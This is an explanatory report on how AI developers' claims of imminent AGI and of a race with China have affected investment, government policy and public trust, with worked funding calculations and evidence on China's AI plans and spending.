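# How AI developers' claims about imminent AGI and competition with China affect funding and public trust

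## What developers claim and how a claim can bring in money

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all such work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said in 2018 that its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. It and the other frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind) have talked about AGI to investors, governments and voters ever since. The chips, data centres and power supplies behind the models cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and the developers have to persuade others to pay for them.

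AI developers repeatedly make two claims. The imminence claim is that AGI, or something close to it, will arrive within a few years. The race claim is that a rival country, now nearly always China, will build advanced AI first unless the developers' own side moves faster or spends more. Critics call much of this hype, meaning talk that goes beyond the evidence and helps raise money, attention or support. People often disagree about whether a particular claim is hype.

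In an interview that TIME published on 26 August 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that by the end of the year the company would have a system he would consider AGI. Mark Chen, who leads OpenAI's research, put progress toward that goal at about 80%. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) notes that this was an internal estimate and that no scale exists for checking it. Eight days after the interview was published, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

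Altman made the race claim in a Washington Post opinion piece in July 2024. He argued that either the United States and its allies or authoritarian governments would shape AI, and that the American lead was not guaranteed. He wanted the US government to help with security and with building data centres and power plants.

The idea of beating a rival to AI is not new, and the rival has not always been China. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to propose an AI lab. If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The journalist Brian Merchant reprints the email in his history of OpenAI's business model, written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of fear that Japan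 would dominate AI. AI Now's *AI's False Gods* (2025) calls the programme a failure even on its own terms.

### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that can "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is harder to apply than it sounds. Economically valuable work includes nursing and plumbing, and "most" could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages, each of which would give a different answer.

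OpenAI and Microsoft used a different definition of AGI when money depended on it. Under the terms of its investment, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, so the companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. Willison (2026) traces the wording through the years in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. According to documents that came to light in December 2024, the companies had agreed that AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 they agreed instead that a panel of independent experts would verify any declaration of AGI. At the time, Microsoft (2025) valued its stake in OpenAI at roughly $135 billion. In April 2026 the companies agreed that payments between them would no longer depend on technical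 progress, and Willison concluded that the clause was no longer in effect.

So Brockman's announcement of the AGI era that September triggered nothing in the Microsoft contract. According to the technology writer Siegler, he said as much at the launch briefing, where he said AGI was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's written launch materials did not formally claim to have built AGI (Business Standard, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). Days before the launch, Altman had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and at best an irrelevant marketing one (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

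Other companies describe AGI in their own ways. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, dislikes the term and talks of "geniuses in a data center". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta promised "full general intelligence" to power his company's products, one of several such statements that Fortune (2025) collected. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models already had AGI, because they could do things nobody had trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas separates how general a system is from how capable it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early language models were general but not very capable. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, says today's systems still don't qualify because they need the whole internet to learn what a person learns from far less. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, interviewed Agüera y Arcas and Bach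 and found that AGI arrived years ago by some definitions and hasn't arrived by others.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived with Astra but did not define AGI. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that Huang was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat", and said Astra met one or two of his own ten criteria (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Marcus and Miles Brundage had proposed ten difficult tasks and said success on eight would be strong evidence of generality.

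AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with decades of proposed tests and states that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. Scores on a single test can also depend on the setup. On ARC-AGI-3, which drops an AI into unfamiliar game-like worlds without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% under the standard rules and 99.9% with software that let it keep its own reasoning between moves. ARC Prize, which runs the test, says that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

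The progress is still real, and outsiders can check claims about test scores. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Business Standard gives its score for operating a computer as 72.6%, against 65.7% for the model before it. Outsiders can't check a forecast of "AGI by the end of 2026" in the same way when the forecaster also decides what counts as AGI.

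### How a promise attracts money

In the spring of 2019 the journalist Connie Loizos asked Altman how OpenAI planned to make money. He said he had no idea. The company had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, Altman told them they could laugh, but he believed this would happen. Microsoft invested that July, and OpenAI said in its announcement that its work needed a lot of capital for computing power and that it would license some "pre-AGI technologies" to cover the cost.

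Sociologists have long studied the effects of claims about future technologies, mostly in industries other than AI. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*, a 2006 article by Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente, brings this work together. It argues that such claims attract investment, give people roles to play and tell them what to prepare for before the technology exists. It also discusses a finding that people close to the research tend to be less certain than people who hear about it from a distance. AI may be an exception, because some of the boldest forecasts come from the people running the labs.

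In the 1990s, Van Lente described a cycle in which promises turn into requirements. Applied to AI, it would work roughly as follows. A developer says that bigger models will lead to AGI, and investors and officials accept this as plausible and put it on their agendas. The developer must then buy the computing power it said it needed, its competitors must keep up, and ministers without an AGI strategy start to look negligent. The money lets the developer work for years without a profit, and whatever it produces in that time supports its next promise.

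Moore's law, the standard example, is Gordon Moore's 1965 forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. The forecast held for decades partly because chip makers expected their rivals to plan around it and so did the same. Raising money on a promise can therefore help make it true, and van Lente's cycle does not imply that the promise was false.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes ordinary hype from what he calls deep hype. Ordinary hype gathers around a product, peaks, and soon ends in disappointment when the product falls short. Deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some undefined date, so nobody can check the promise in the present and the disappointment never quite comes. Because the promise is vague, investors with quite different hopes can all back it. As evidence, he cites Microsoft's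 $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023 and the round of up to $40 billion that the Japanese investor SoftBank led in April 2025, at a valuation of $300 billion.

Microsoft also had an ordinary commercial reason to make the $10 billion deal, which weakens the argument that AGI claims brought in the money. ChatGPT had come out two months earlier and was quickly attracting users. Belsunces Gonçalves says that AGI timelines often shift with funding cycles, but his paper is theoretical, relies on a selection of public statements and offers no data on this. The idea that the date is left undefined also no longer fits very well, because Altman gave himself four months in August 2026, though AGI itself remains undefined.

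### A $10 billion grant

A government can reasonably fund a project that is unlikely to succeed. Suppose a developer asks for a $10 billion grant, and AGI would be worth $1 trillion to the country that builds it. The grant breaks even if it raises the country's chance of building AGI by one percentage point, since 1% of $1 trillion is $10 billion.

The race claim makes the sum easier to meet. Suppose the country would also lose $1 trillion if its rival succeeded. Write *a* for the chance the grant adds to one's own side, *r* for the chance it takes away from the rival, *G* for the gain and *L* for the loss. The grant pays when

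*aG* + *rL* > $10 billion.

If *G* and *L* are both $1 trillion, an extra half point is enough, provided that it comes entirely out of the rival's chance. If it comes out of the chance that nobody builds AGI, *r* is zero and the country needs the full point again.

Small changes in the assumptions move the answer a long way:

| Assumption | Points the $10 billion must add |
|---|---|
| $1 trillion gain, immediate, all of it to the country | 1 |
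| The rival's success would also cost $1 trillion, and the added chance comes out of the rival's | 0.5 |
| The $1 trillion gain arrives in ten years (5% annual discount) | 1.6 |
| The public gets a fifth of the $1 trillion, shareholders the rest | 5 |
| The gain is $10 trillion | 0.1 |

The claim that AGI is imminent affects the third row, because the sooner AGI arrives, the less the discount reduces the benefit. The calculation also assumes that private investors wouldn't have put up the money anyway, that the rival doesn't respond with a grant of its own, and that hurrying does no damage. If hurrying adds half a percentage point to the chance of a $2 trillion accident, the expected cost is $10 billion, which cancels the whole benefit.

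The main difficulty is estimating *a*. Telling a 20% chance of success from a 21% chance, with ordinary statistical confidence, would take about 25,000 grants of each kind, and there will be only one grant. An official who is told that the grant adds one percentage point can't tell whether it really adds a tenth of a point, in which case the country would lose $9 billion on average. The applicant usually has the most detailed opinion about *a*, and also tends to supply *G*, the promised gain. If the promised gain is ten times larger, the increase in the chance of success needed to justify the grant falls to a tenth, so a big enough promise can justify nearly any grant on a probability too small for anyone to dispute. Paying in stages, against results that outsiders can measure, gets around some of this, but the official still won't know what the last stage is worth.

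### Why they say it

Many people think claims about imminent AGI are a sales pitch. AI Now calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so large that it overrides every objection about cost or climate and keeps investment flowing into the biggest firms. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, that businesses have made big investments "and they have to pay off". He thinks companies' warnings about AI's dangers serve the same end, because a company that says only it can be trusted to control such a dangerous technology is asking everyone to depend on it.

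A related interpretation is that developers make these claims to get favourable rules. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that talk of an AGI arms race serves to justify heavy spending and lets private firms shape policy in their own interest. AI Now says that the Biden and Trump administrations both used investment, executive power and light regulation to help American firms get ahead.

Developers may also sincerely believe their claims. Altman's 2015 email is decent evidence of this because he wrote it years before OpenAI had anything to sell, though he was also trying to recruit a very rich man. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, told Barfield that people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work at the companies betting on them, which would explain the claims without assuming insincerity. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of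 the most eminent scientists in the field, also warn about powerful AI, and neither sells a chatbot. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*, Altman admitted to the podcaster David Senra that the industry was too ambitious on timelines and that he was among those who got it wrong, which he probably would not have done if he cared only about sales.

A desire for funding can easily mix with sincere interest in the subject. John McCarthy said in 1973 that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" because he was trying to get money for a summer study, but he also spent his life on the subject. Even *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), which is hostile to the whole genre of such claims, blames vague theory and the worldviews of the people involved as well as opportunism.

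If someone proved that a developer said "AGI is near" purely to raise money, the statement would be poor evidence, because the developer would have made it whether or not AGI was near. That wouldn't show that AGI is far away. Nor does sincerity show that a claim is true. By his own account, Altman believed the soft promise of 2019, that OpenAI would build an AGI and ask it how to earn a return for investors. Five years later, when OpenAI was projecting $3.4 billion in annualised revenue, the money came from selling chatbots and access to its models. Finding out whether a claim is true requires examining the AI. Until then, knowing the speaker's motive only helps a listener decide how far to rely on the speaker's word.

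More than three-quarters of the researchers who answered a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2025 doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. They had less to gain from their answer than Altman did from his claim, but they answered before the models of 2026 existed.

### What to ask of a claim

To judge one of these episodes, a reader needs to know what the developer said and to whom, what it asked for, what the listener decided, what connects the claim to the decision, and how well the claim held up. The audience matters because a misleading statement is more likely to get a company sued if it appears in a share prospectus than if someone says it on a podcast. The request matters because a claim without one may be only talk, and because requests for more money, fewer rules or limits on China's access to chips would benefit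 different companies.

It is hard to show that a claim led to a decision, because the decision may already have been under way. AI Now presents Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI and SoftBank announced in January 2025, as a response to a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but DeepSeek had released that model only the day before the announcement. A claim and a decision can also share a cause. ChatGPT's success, for example, excited forecasters and investors at the same time. Sometimes an official already wanted a policy and found the claim useful. Listeners also repeat claims, as Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, did with a forecast in 2025, which makes it difficult to tell who persuaded whom.

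Good evidence that a claim influenced a decision would be a contract that mentions AGI, like Microsoft's, a policy document that cites the claim, or a draft that changed after a meeting. It also helps to compare the decision with a similar one made by someone who hadn't heard the claim. Often a decision has several causes whose effects can't be separated. AI Now attributes the Strategic Computing Initiative to fear of Japan, hopes for new weapons and the prospect of private profit. Nobody knows how much the Reagan administration would have spent without the fear of Japan.

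In fairness to the speaker, a claim should be judged by its exact words. Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or much later. Nothing that happens in 2026 can refute that claim, but an investor or minister who remembered only the year could still turn out to be wrong about when powerful AI arrives.

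## The claim that China is running a crash programme to build AGI

In 2017, when OpenAI was a small non-profit laboratory with nothing to sell, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a reference to the American crash programme that built the atomic bomb. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the meetings in The New Yorker in April 2026, after speaking to more than a hundred people with close connections to Altman.

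When officials asked Sam Altman how he knew that China was running such a programme, he answered, "I've heard things." *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he made similar claims at several meetings and promised proof that never came. An official who investigated found no evidence of the project and told reporters that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan* (Landymore) says the official concluded that Altman had made up the claim. The quotation doesn't show that, since people can use rumours they believe as sales pitches. In July 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Altman may have heard a garbled account of it, though this is a guess.

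Altman had called for a Manhattan Project for AI before, in a 2015 email to Elon Musk about getting ahead of Google. Marantz said in an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that the comparison cast China as the Nazis when the subject was national security, and Google when it was business. Kanchwala adds that when Altman spoke to people worried about safety, he talked about the dangers of AGI and the need for countries to coordinate.

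Around the same time, OpenAI's leaders discussed raising money from several governments at once. Page Hedley, then a policy and ethics adviser at the company, had presented ways to avoid an international arms race over AI. According to The New Yorker, Greg Brockman suggested that OpenAI could instead play world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps by starting a bidding war. Staff called it the "countries plan". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, described it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had all held back. Each government would have paid for fear that another would, and none would have been ahead once they had all paid. Clark said the arrangement "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous".

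OpenAI calls this account "ridiculous". According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, the company says that at most "ideas were batted around at a high level" about encouraging cooperation between nations. Marantz recalled that the company also said in its defence that it had talked about giving the technology to governments, not selling it. Clark now works for Anthropic, a competitor, so he has some reason to remember the plan unfavourably. But The New Yorker says it reviewed documents from the time, and that the plan was popular with executives, who dropped it only after employees discussed quitting.

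None of these accounts mentions any government money reaching OpenAI as a result of either pitch. The claim about China seems to have failed in 2017 with the one audience equipped to check it. Microsoft supplied the capital two years later. The Pentagon made a deal with OpenAI in early 2026, but it was buying AI for military use after falling out with Anthropic, which had refused to let its models be used to launch autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance.

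### The Commission's Manhattan Project

Other people soon made milder versions of the claim, without relying on AGI, to audiences with less access to secret intelligence. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, traces the idea from China's 2017 plan onwards. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese companies. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, cited China's plans and resources when it asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending.

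AGI entered the discussion later, especially after ChatGPT. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the survival of the free world was at stake, and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and electrical power. He predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up to AGI". Soon afterwards he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly managed over $1.5 billion by 2026.

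Congress set up the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. In November 2024, all 12 commissioners approved its *2024 Report to Congress*. The first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, though the Commission did not say how much funding it should get. The Commission also recommended giving the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill the government's orders before anyone else's.

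The recommendation belongs to the report's technology chapter, the Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), which offers less evidence for it than a reader would expect. The commissioners show that China has run crash programmes before. Project 596 produced an atomic bomb in 1964, and later state research programmes funded, among other things, a supercomputer that was briefly the world's fastest. They also show that Xi Jinping wants China to lead in AI. But they found that the United States was ahead in advanced chips, computing capacity and AI models, and that China was having "mixed success". Critics pointed out that the report, at nearly 800 pages, mentioned AGI only in connection with the recommendation. The report shows that China wants to lead in AI, but not that it is running a programme to build AGI. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, nevertheless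 told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. He was then an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the Pentagon.

Critics also found mistakes. The commissioners referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and once called OpenAI a closed model when it is a company. These slips are embarrassing but matter less than the Commission's definition of AGI. It wrote that AGI would be as good as or better than people in all areas of thinking, and also that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equalled people would meet the first definition but not the second. Officials paying contractors to "acquire" AGI would need to know which one applied, and OpenAI and Microsoft had already discovered how much money can depend on such a definition.

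Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who says he put the idea to his colleagues, defended it to Axios (2025) without relying on evidence about China. He said the United States should always assume that China's progress will surprise it, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China is further ahead than they thought. He has a point, because intelligence agencies do miss things, and DeepSeek's R1 model had surprised many people a few weeks before he spoke. But an official who followed this advice would build the same programme whether China had one or not, so the advice is useless for deciding how big the programme should be. It also removes the check that caught Altman's claim in 2017. Asked whether people might lose control of AGI, Kuiken said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one.

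Congress has not set up the programme the Commission proposed. When Kuiken spoke in February 2025, members were busy with a budget bill. That June, the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described recent Congresses as having passed mainly targeted AI provisions. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its own requests on AI. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* lists child protection, data centres, workforce training and a national standard that would override some state laws, but no AGI programme. Private spending had also made the Commission's proposal look small. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, very roughly $30 billion in today's prices, and four American technology companies spent more than ten times the inflation-adjusted figure on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone.

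Trump administration officials took up the idea of a race more readily than the idea of imminent AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan in July 2025, and OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the plan. Yet Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant the world running on American technology. By that definition the race is for customers, and a crash programme to build AGI would be poorly suited to winning it.

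### China's plans and China's spending

China's 2017 AI plan, which started the alarm, set a target of an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, about $150 billion at the time. Although that is a large target for an industry, it is very small for a technology that is supposed to do most human intellectual work. The plan also promised laws and ethical rules for AI.

Later plans are similar. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the "AI+ Initiative", which sets targets for adopting AI in industry, science, public services and government. According to Transformer, it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but a government spending heavily on one path would have little reason to talk about exploring several.

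Part of the confusion comes from translation. The Chinese term puts "general" in front of "artificial intelligence", and English translators sometimes render it as "general AI" and sometimes as "AGI". *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) explains that Chinese documents use the term for broadly capable AI that raises productivity and suits particular industries, and do not equate it with human intelligence. Luong is an analyst at the same Commission that had recommended a Manhattan Project-style AGI programme 16 months earlier. The term alone is weak evidence of China's aims, because a Chinese scientist who did want to build human-level AI would use it too.

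In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke found no sign of major Chinese state investment in a Manhattan-type project. They reported that most of the influential policy advisers in China doubted that AGI was imminent, and that China's top leaders had not made it a national priority. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says Chinese officials ask what a technology can do for their economic, political and social goals five years from now. Beijing has also not moved to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a state effort on the American model would need.

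Some Chinese companies do want to build AGI, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, whose chief executives have all said so. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the spring of 2026, including its public share sale, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several leading Chinese scientists doubt that making language models bigger will produce AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, thinks a truly general system must be able to act in the physical world. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, thinks so too.

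Luong gives figures for how much each side puts in and what it gets out:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI capital spending by the largest cloud companies, 2025 | at least $350 billion | under $40 billion |
| Forecast for 2026 | more than $400 billion | about the same as 2025 |
| Computing used to train one of the largest models of 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ operations (Grok 4) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations (Qwen3-Max) |
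| Score of a leading model on the Artificial Analysis index, early 2026 | 47 (GPT-5.2) | 47 (Kimi K2.5) |
| Price of that model per million tokens | $4.81 | $1.20 |

Bank of America put China's 2025 spending much higher, at up to $98 billion. By that estimate, the American companies outspent China by about three and a half to one, and by the lower estimate, about nine to one. Neither ratio measures spending on AGI, since most data centres also serve ordinary customers. Even so, both are hard to reconcile with Alexandr Wang's statement to a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. At the time, Wang headed the data company Scale AI, which won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022.

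Low spending doesn't prove a lack of ambition. American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for labs that have so little of it. If the chip shortage explains the low spending, the strategy could change when more chips arrive. Luong calls it an open question whether China prefers its approach or adopted it out of necessity. Outsiders can't rule out a secret programme, though a large one would need so many chips, power stations and researchers that it would be difficult to hide.

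### How close the Chinese companies are

The bottom half of the table gives better grounds for taking the race claim seriously. In January 2026 a Chinese model matched one of OpenAI's on a broad index of tests at a quarter of the price, though Chinese companies had spent a fraction as much as American ones over the previous year. American companies then pulled ahead again, and Chinese companies followed. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Kimi is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind the closed models.

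The size of the gap depends on what one measures. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compared only hacking skills and put open-weight models six to seven months behind. Both comparisons leave out models that American companies have built but not released, so the real gap is probably larger. Even so, half a year is a short lead in a technology that a country hopes to monopolise.

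In September 2026 three US security agencies gave one explanation for the short lead when they accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distilling a model means training another model on its answers to many questions, which costs far less than working everything out from scratch. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor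 among several.

If the American official is right, the accusation weakens the case for speeding up American AI development. A company that trains on a rival's answers can stay close behind but can't easily overtake it that way, and each better American model gives the company better answers to learn from. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, published a similar argument by scholars who hold that AI knowledge leaks and that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. The remedy for distillation would be to guard the models more closely, which is different from funding bigger ones.

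Chinese companies compete hard in AI, but the claim that China is racing to AGI also implies that China is aiming at AGI in particular and intends to reach it first. The evidence so far is against this being true of the Chinese state. It fits Chinese companies better, though they have much less money than the companies they are chasing. Ó hÉigeartaigh, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), writes that the race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

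A defender of the race claim can answer that intentions don't matter. If AGI turns out to come from continuing to improve the models everyone is already improving, then a company trying only to sell a better coding assistant is also on the way to AGI, whatever the Five-Year Plan calls its work. The progress of 2026 makes this argument stronger than it was when the Commission wrote its report. The argument shows that China could reach AGI soon after the United States does, and perhaps before. It doesn't show that the first to arrive wins, which the case for haste depends on. Aschenbrenner and others believe that whoever gets there first gains a lasting military and economic advantage. An essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the Chinese labs as "doggedly in pursuit" and draws the opposite conclusion. If an American lab built superintelligence, the Chinese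 labs would probably follow closely, as the Soviet Union followed with the bomb, so the American monopoly wouldn't last unless the advantage were decisive at once.

### Whether the claim can make itself true

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that the idea of a race could push developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict, even if no race existed. ÓhÉigeartaigh has since argued that the story of a race for AI dominance began as a fiction, that Americans and their associates have done nearly all the work of promoting it, and that many of them stand to gain from it.

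This false claim could become true if American officials act on it. They hear that China is racing to AGI and decide to race too. They fund a programme, or restrict China's access to chips, and say publicly that the aim is dominance. Chinese officials who had thought of AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity now have to consider that the Americans may be right about AGI and mean to use it against them. They start their own programme, which the Americans discover and take as proof that the original claim was true.

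This changes the calculation for the $10 billion grant, which assumed that the rival doesn't respond. If building AGI is still worth $1 trillion, and the rival building it would still do $1 trillion in damage, a grant that adds 1.5 percentage points to the country's own chance is worth $15 billion, which is more than it costs. But if the grant also alarms the rival into a programme that adds one point to the rival's chance, the expected damage rises by $10 billion, so the country gets a net benefit of only $5 billion for the $10 billion it spent.

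There is some evidence that China reacts in this way. The Commission's own chapter reports that in March 2023, five months after Washington imposed sweeping chip export controls, the State Council cited foreign "containment" as a reason to speed up technological self-reliance. However, China was responding to a US action, and its response concerned technology in general. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, provides a smaller piece of evidence. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the United States released its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying the country is in a race for global dominance in AI. One Chinese participant said that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

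The argument has weak points. China had ambitions in AI before American officials began to talk about AGI, and its labs have commercial reasons to pursue better models whatever Washington says. American policy has also been less consistent than the argument requires. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to race if the idea takes hold, but also notes that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. Chinese officials can see that this is odd behaviour for a government that believes it is in a race for survival.

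Much of the published case against the race claim also traces back to Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, the Wire China article and the research behind the Transformer article, and whom other papers quote. Luong and Sheehan reached compatible views of China's priorities from their own work, which strengthens the case. But their evidence mostly covers what Beijing had planned up to the spring of 2026, and officials can change their minds quickly after a year like this one.

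If Beijing does announce an AGI programme, people who said China was racing will feel vindicated, and so will people who said the talk would make it race. Deciding who was right would require Chinese records showing what officials were responding to. The same problem already exists on a smaller scale with the Five-Year Plan, which includes a sentence on general AI, although the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, seven months earlier, did not mention it. In the meantime, models had improved everywhere and American talk of a race had continued, and either could explain the addition. Another possible explanation is that a five-year plan covers more subjects than a programme for getting factories and hospitals to use AI.

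## OpenAI's requests to the US government in 2025

On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, Donald Trump announced Stargate, a new company that would build data centres for OpenAI, at the White House with Sam Altman, Oracle's Larry Ellison and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son. In OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the partners said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years, starting immediately with $100 billion, and that the project would "secure American leadership in AI". Son, named as the venture's leader in Gerut's *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son will lead massive $500 billion Stargate project* (2025), told the audience that AGI was coming "very, very soon". Trump named China as a competitor and offered to use emergency declarations to get power plants built.

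The setting of the announcement made Stargate look like a government programme, but the US government put in no money. SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) lists the first investors as SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. Construction had begun before the announcement. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) dates the first work, at Abilene in Texas, to the spring of 2024, before Trump won the election.

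So Son's remark can't have won federal funding for Stargate. It may have helped persuade the banks and shareholders who would have to supply most of the $500 billion, though nobody can say how many would have declined without it. The partners needed electricity and building permission from Washington, and OpenAI soon asked the government for much more.

### Five requests in March

In February the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what to include in a national AI Action Plan. It received 8,755 comments, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Christopher Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, submitted the company's comment on 13 March. Lehane (2025) wrote in one sentence of the opening paragraph that American industry was approaching AGI and that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". He did not define AGI or give a date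 for it. China's 2017 plan set the 2030 target for AI in general.

To explain why AI would keep improving, Lehane also wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Taken literally, and counting in powers of ten, this means that a $10 billion model is one step more intelligent than a $1 billion model, and the next step costs $100 billion. Nobody would keep paying on those terms unless each step were worth more than ten times as much as the one before. Lehane said that OpenAI believes they are, and called the growth in value "super-exponential". Researchers have measured scaling laws, but mostly for how well a model predicts text. The case for spending ever larger sums depends on OpenAI's belief about the growth in value.

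Another of his principles is that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. This weakens the case for haste, because a country that waited twelve months could have the same capability for a tenth of the price. The claim that the US is in a race with China is a reason not to wait, and Lehane attached it to all five of his requests.

Lehane first asked that companies that voluntarily shared information with the federal government be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models. State legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills in 2025. His example was SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, which the governor had vetoed in September 2024. He argued that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. That's fair, since a California regulator would struggle to fine a company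 based in China. But OpenAI had changed its position, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*. In May 2023, Altman had told a Senate subcommittee that a federal agency should license the most powerful models.

Lehane asked the government to protect the training of models on copyrighted works under "fair use", the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. If Chinese developers could use everything and American ones could not, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". He also wanted officials to weigh in on current lawsuits where important principles were at risk. OpenAI was then a defendant in several copyright lawsuits, including one brought by the New York Times.

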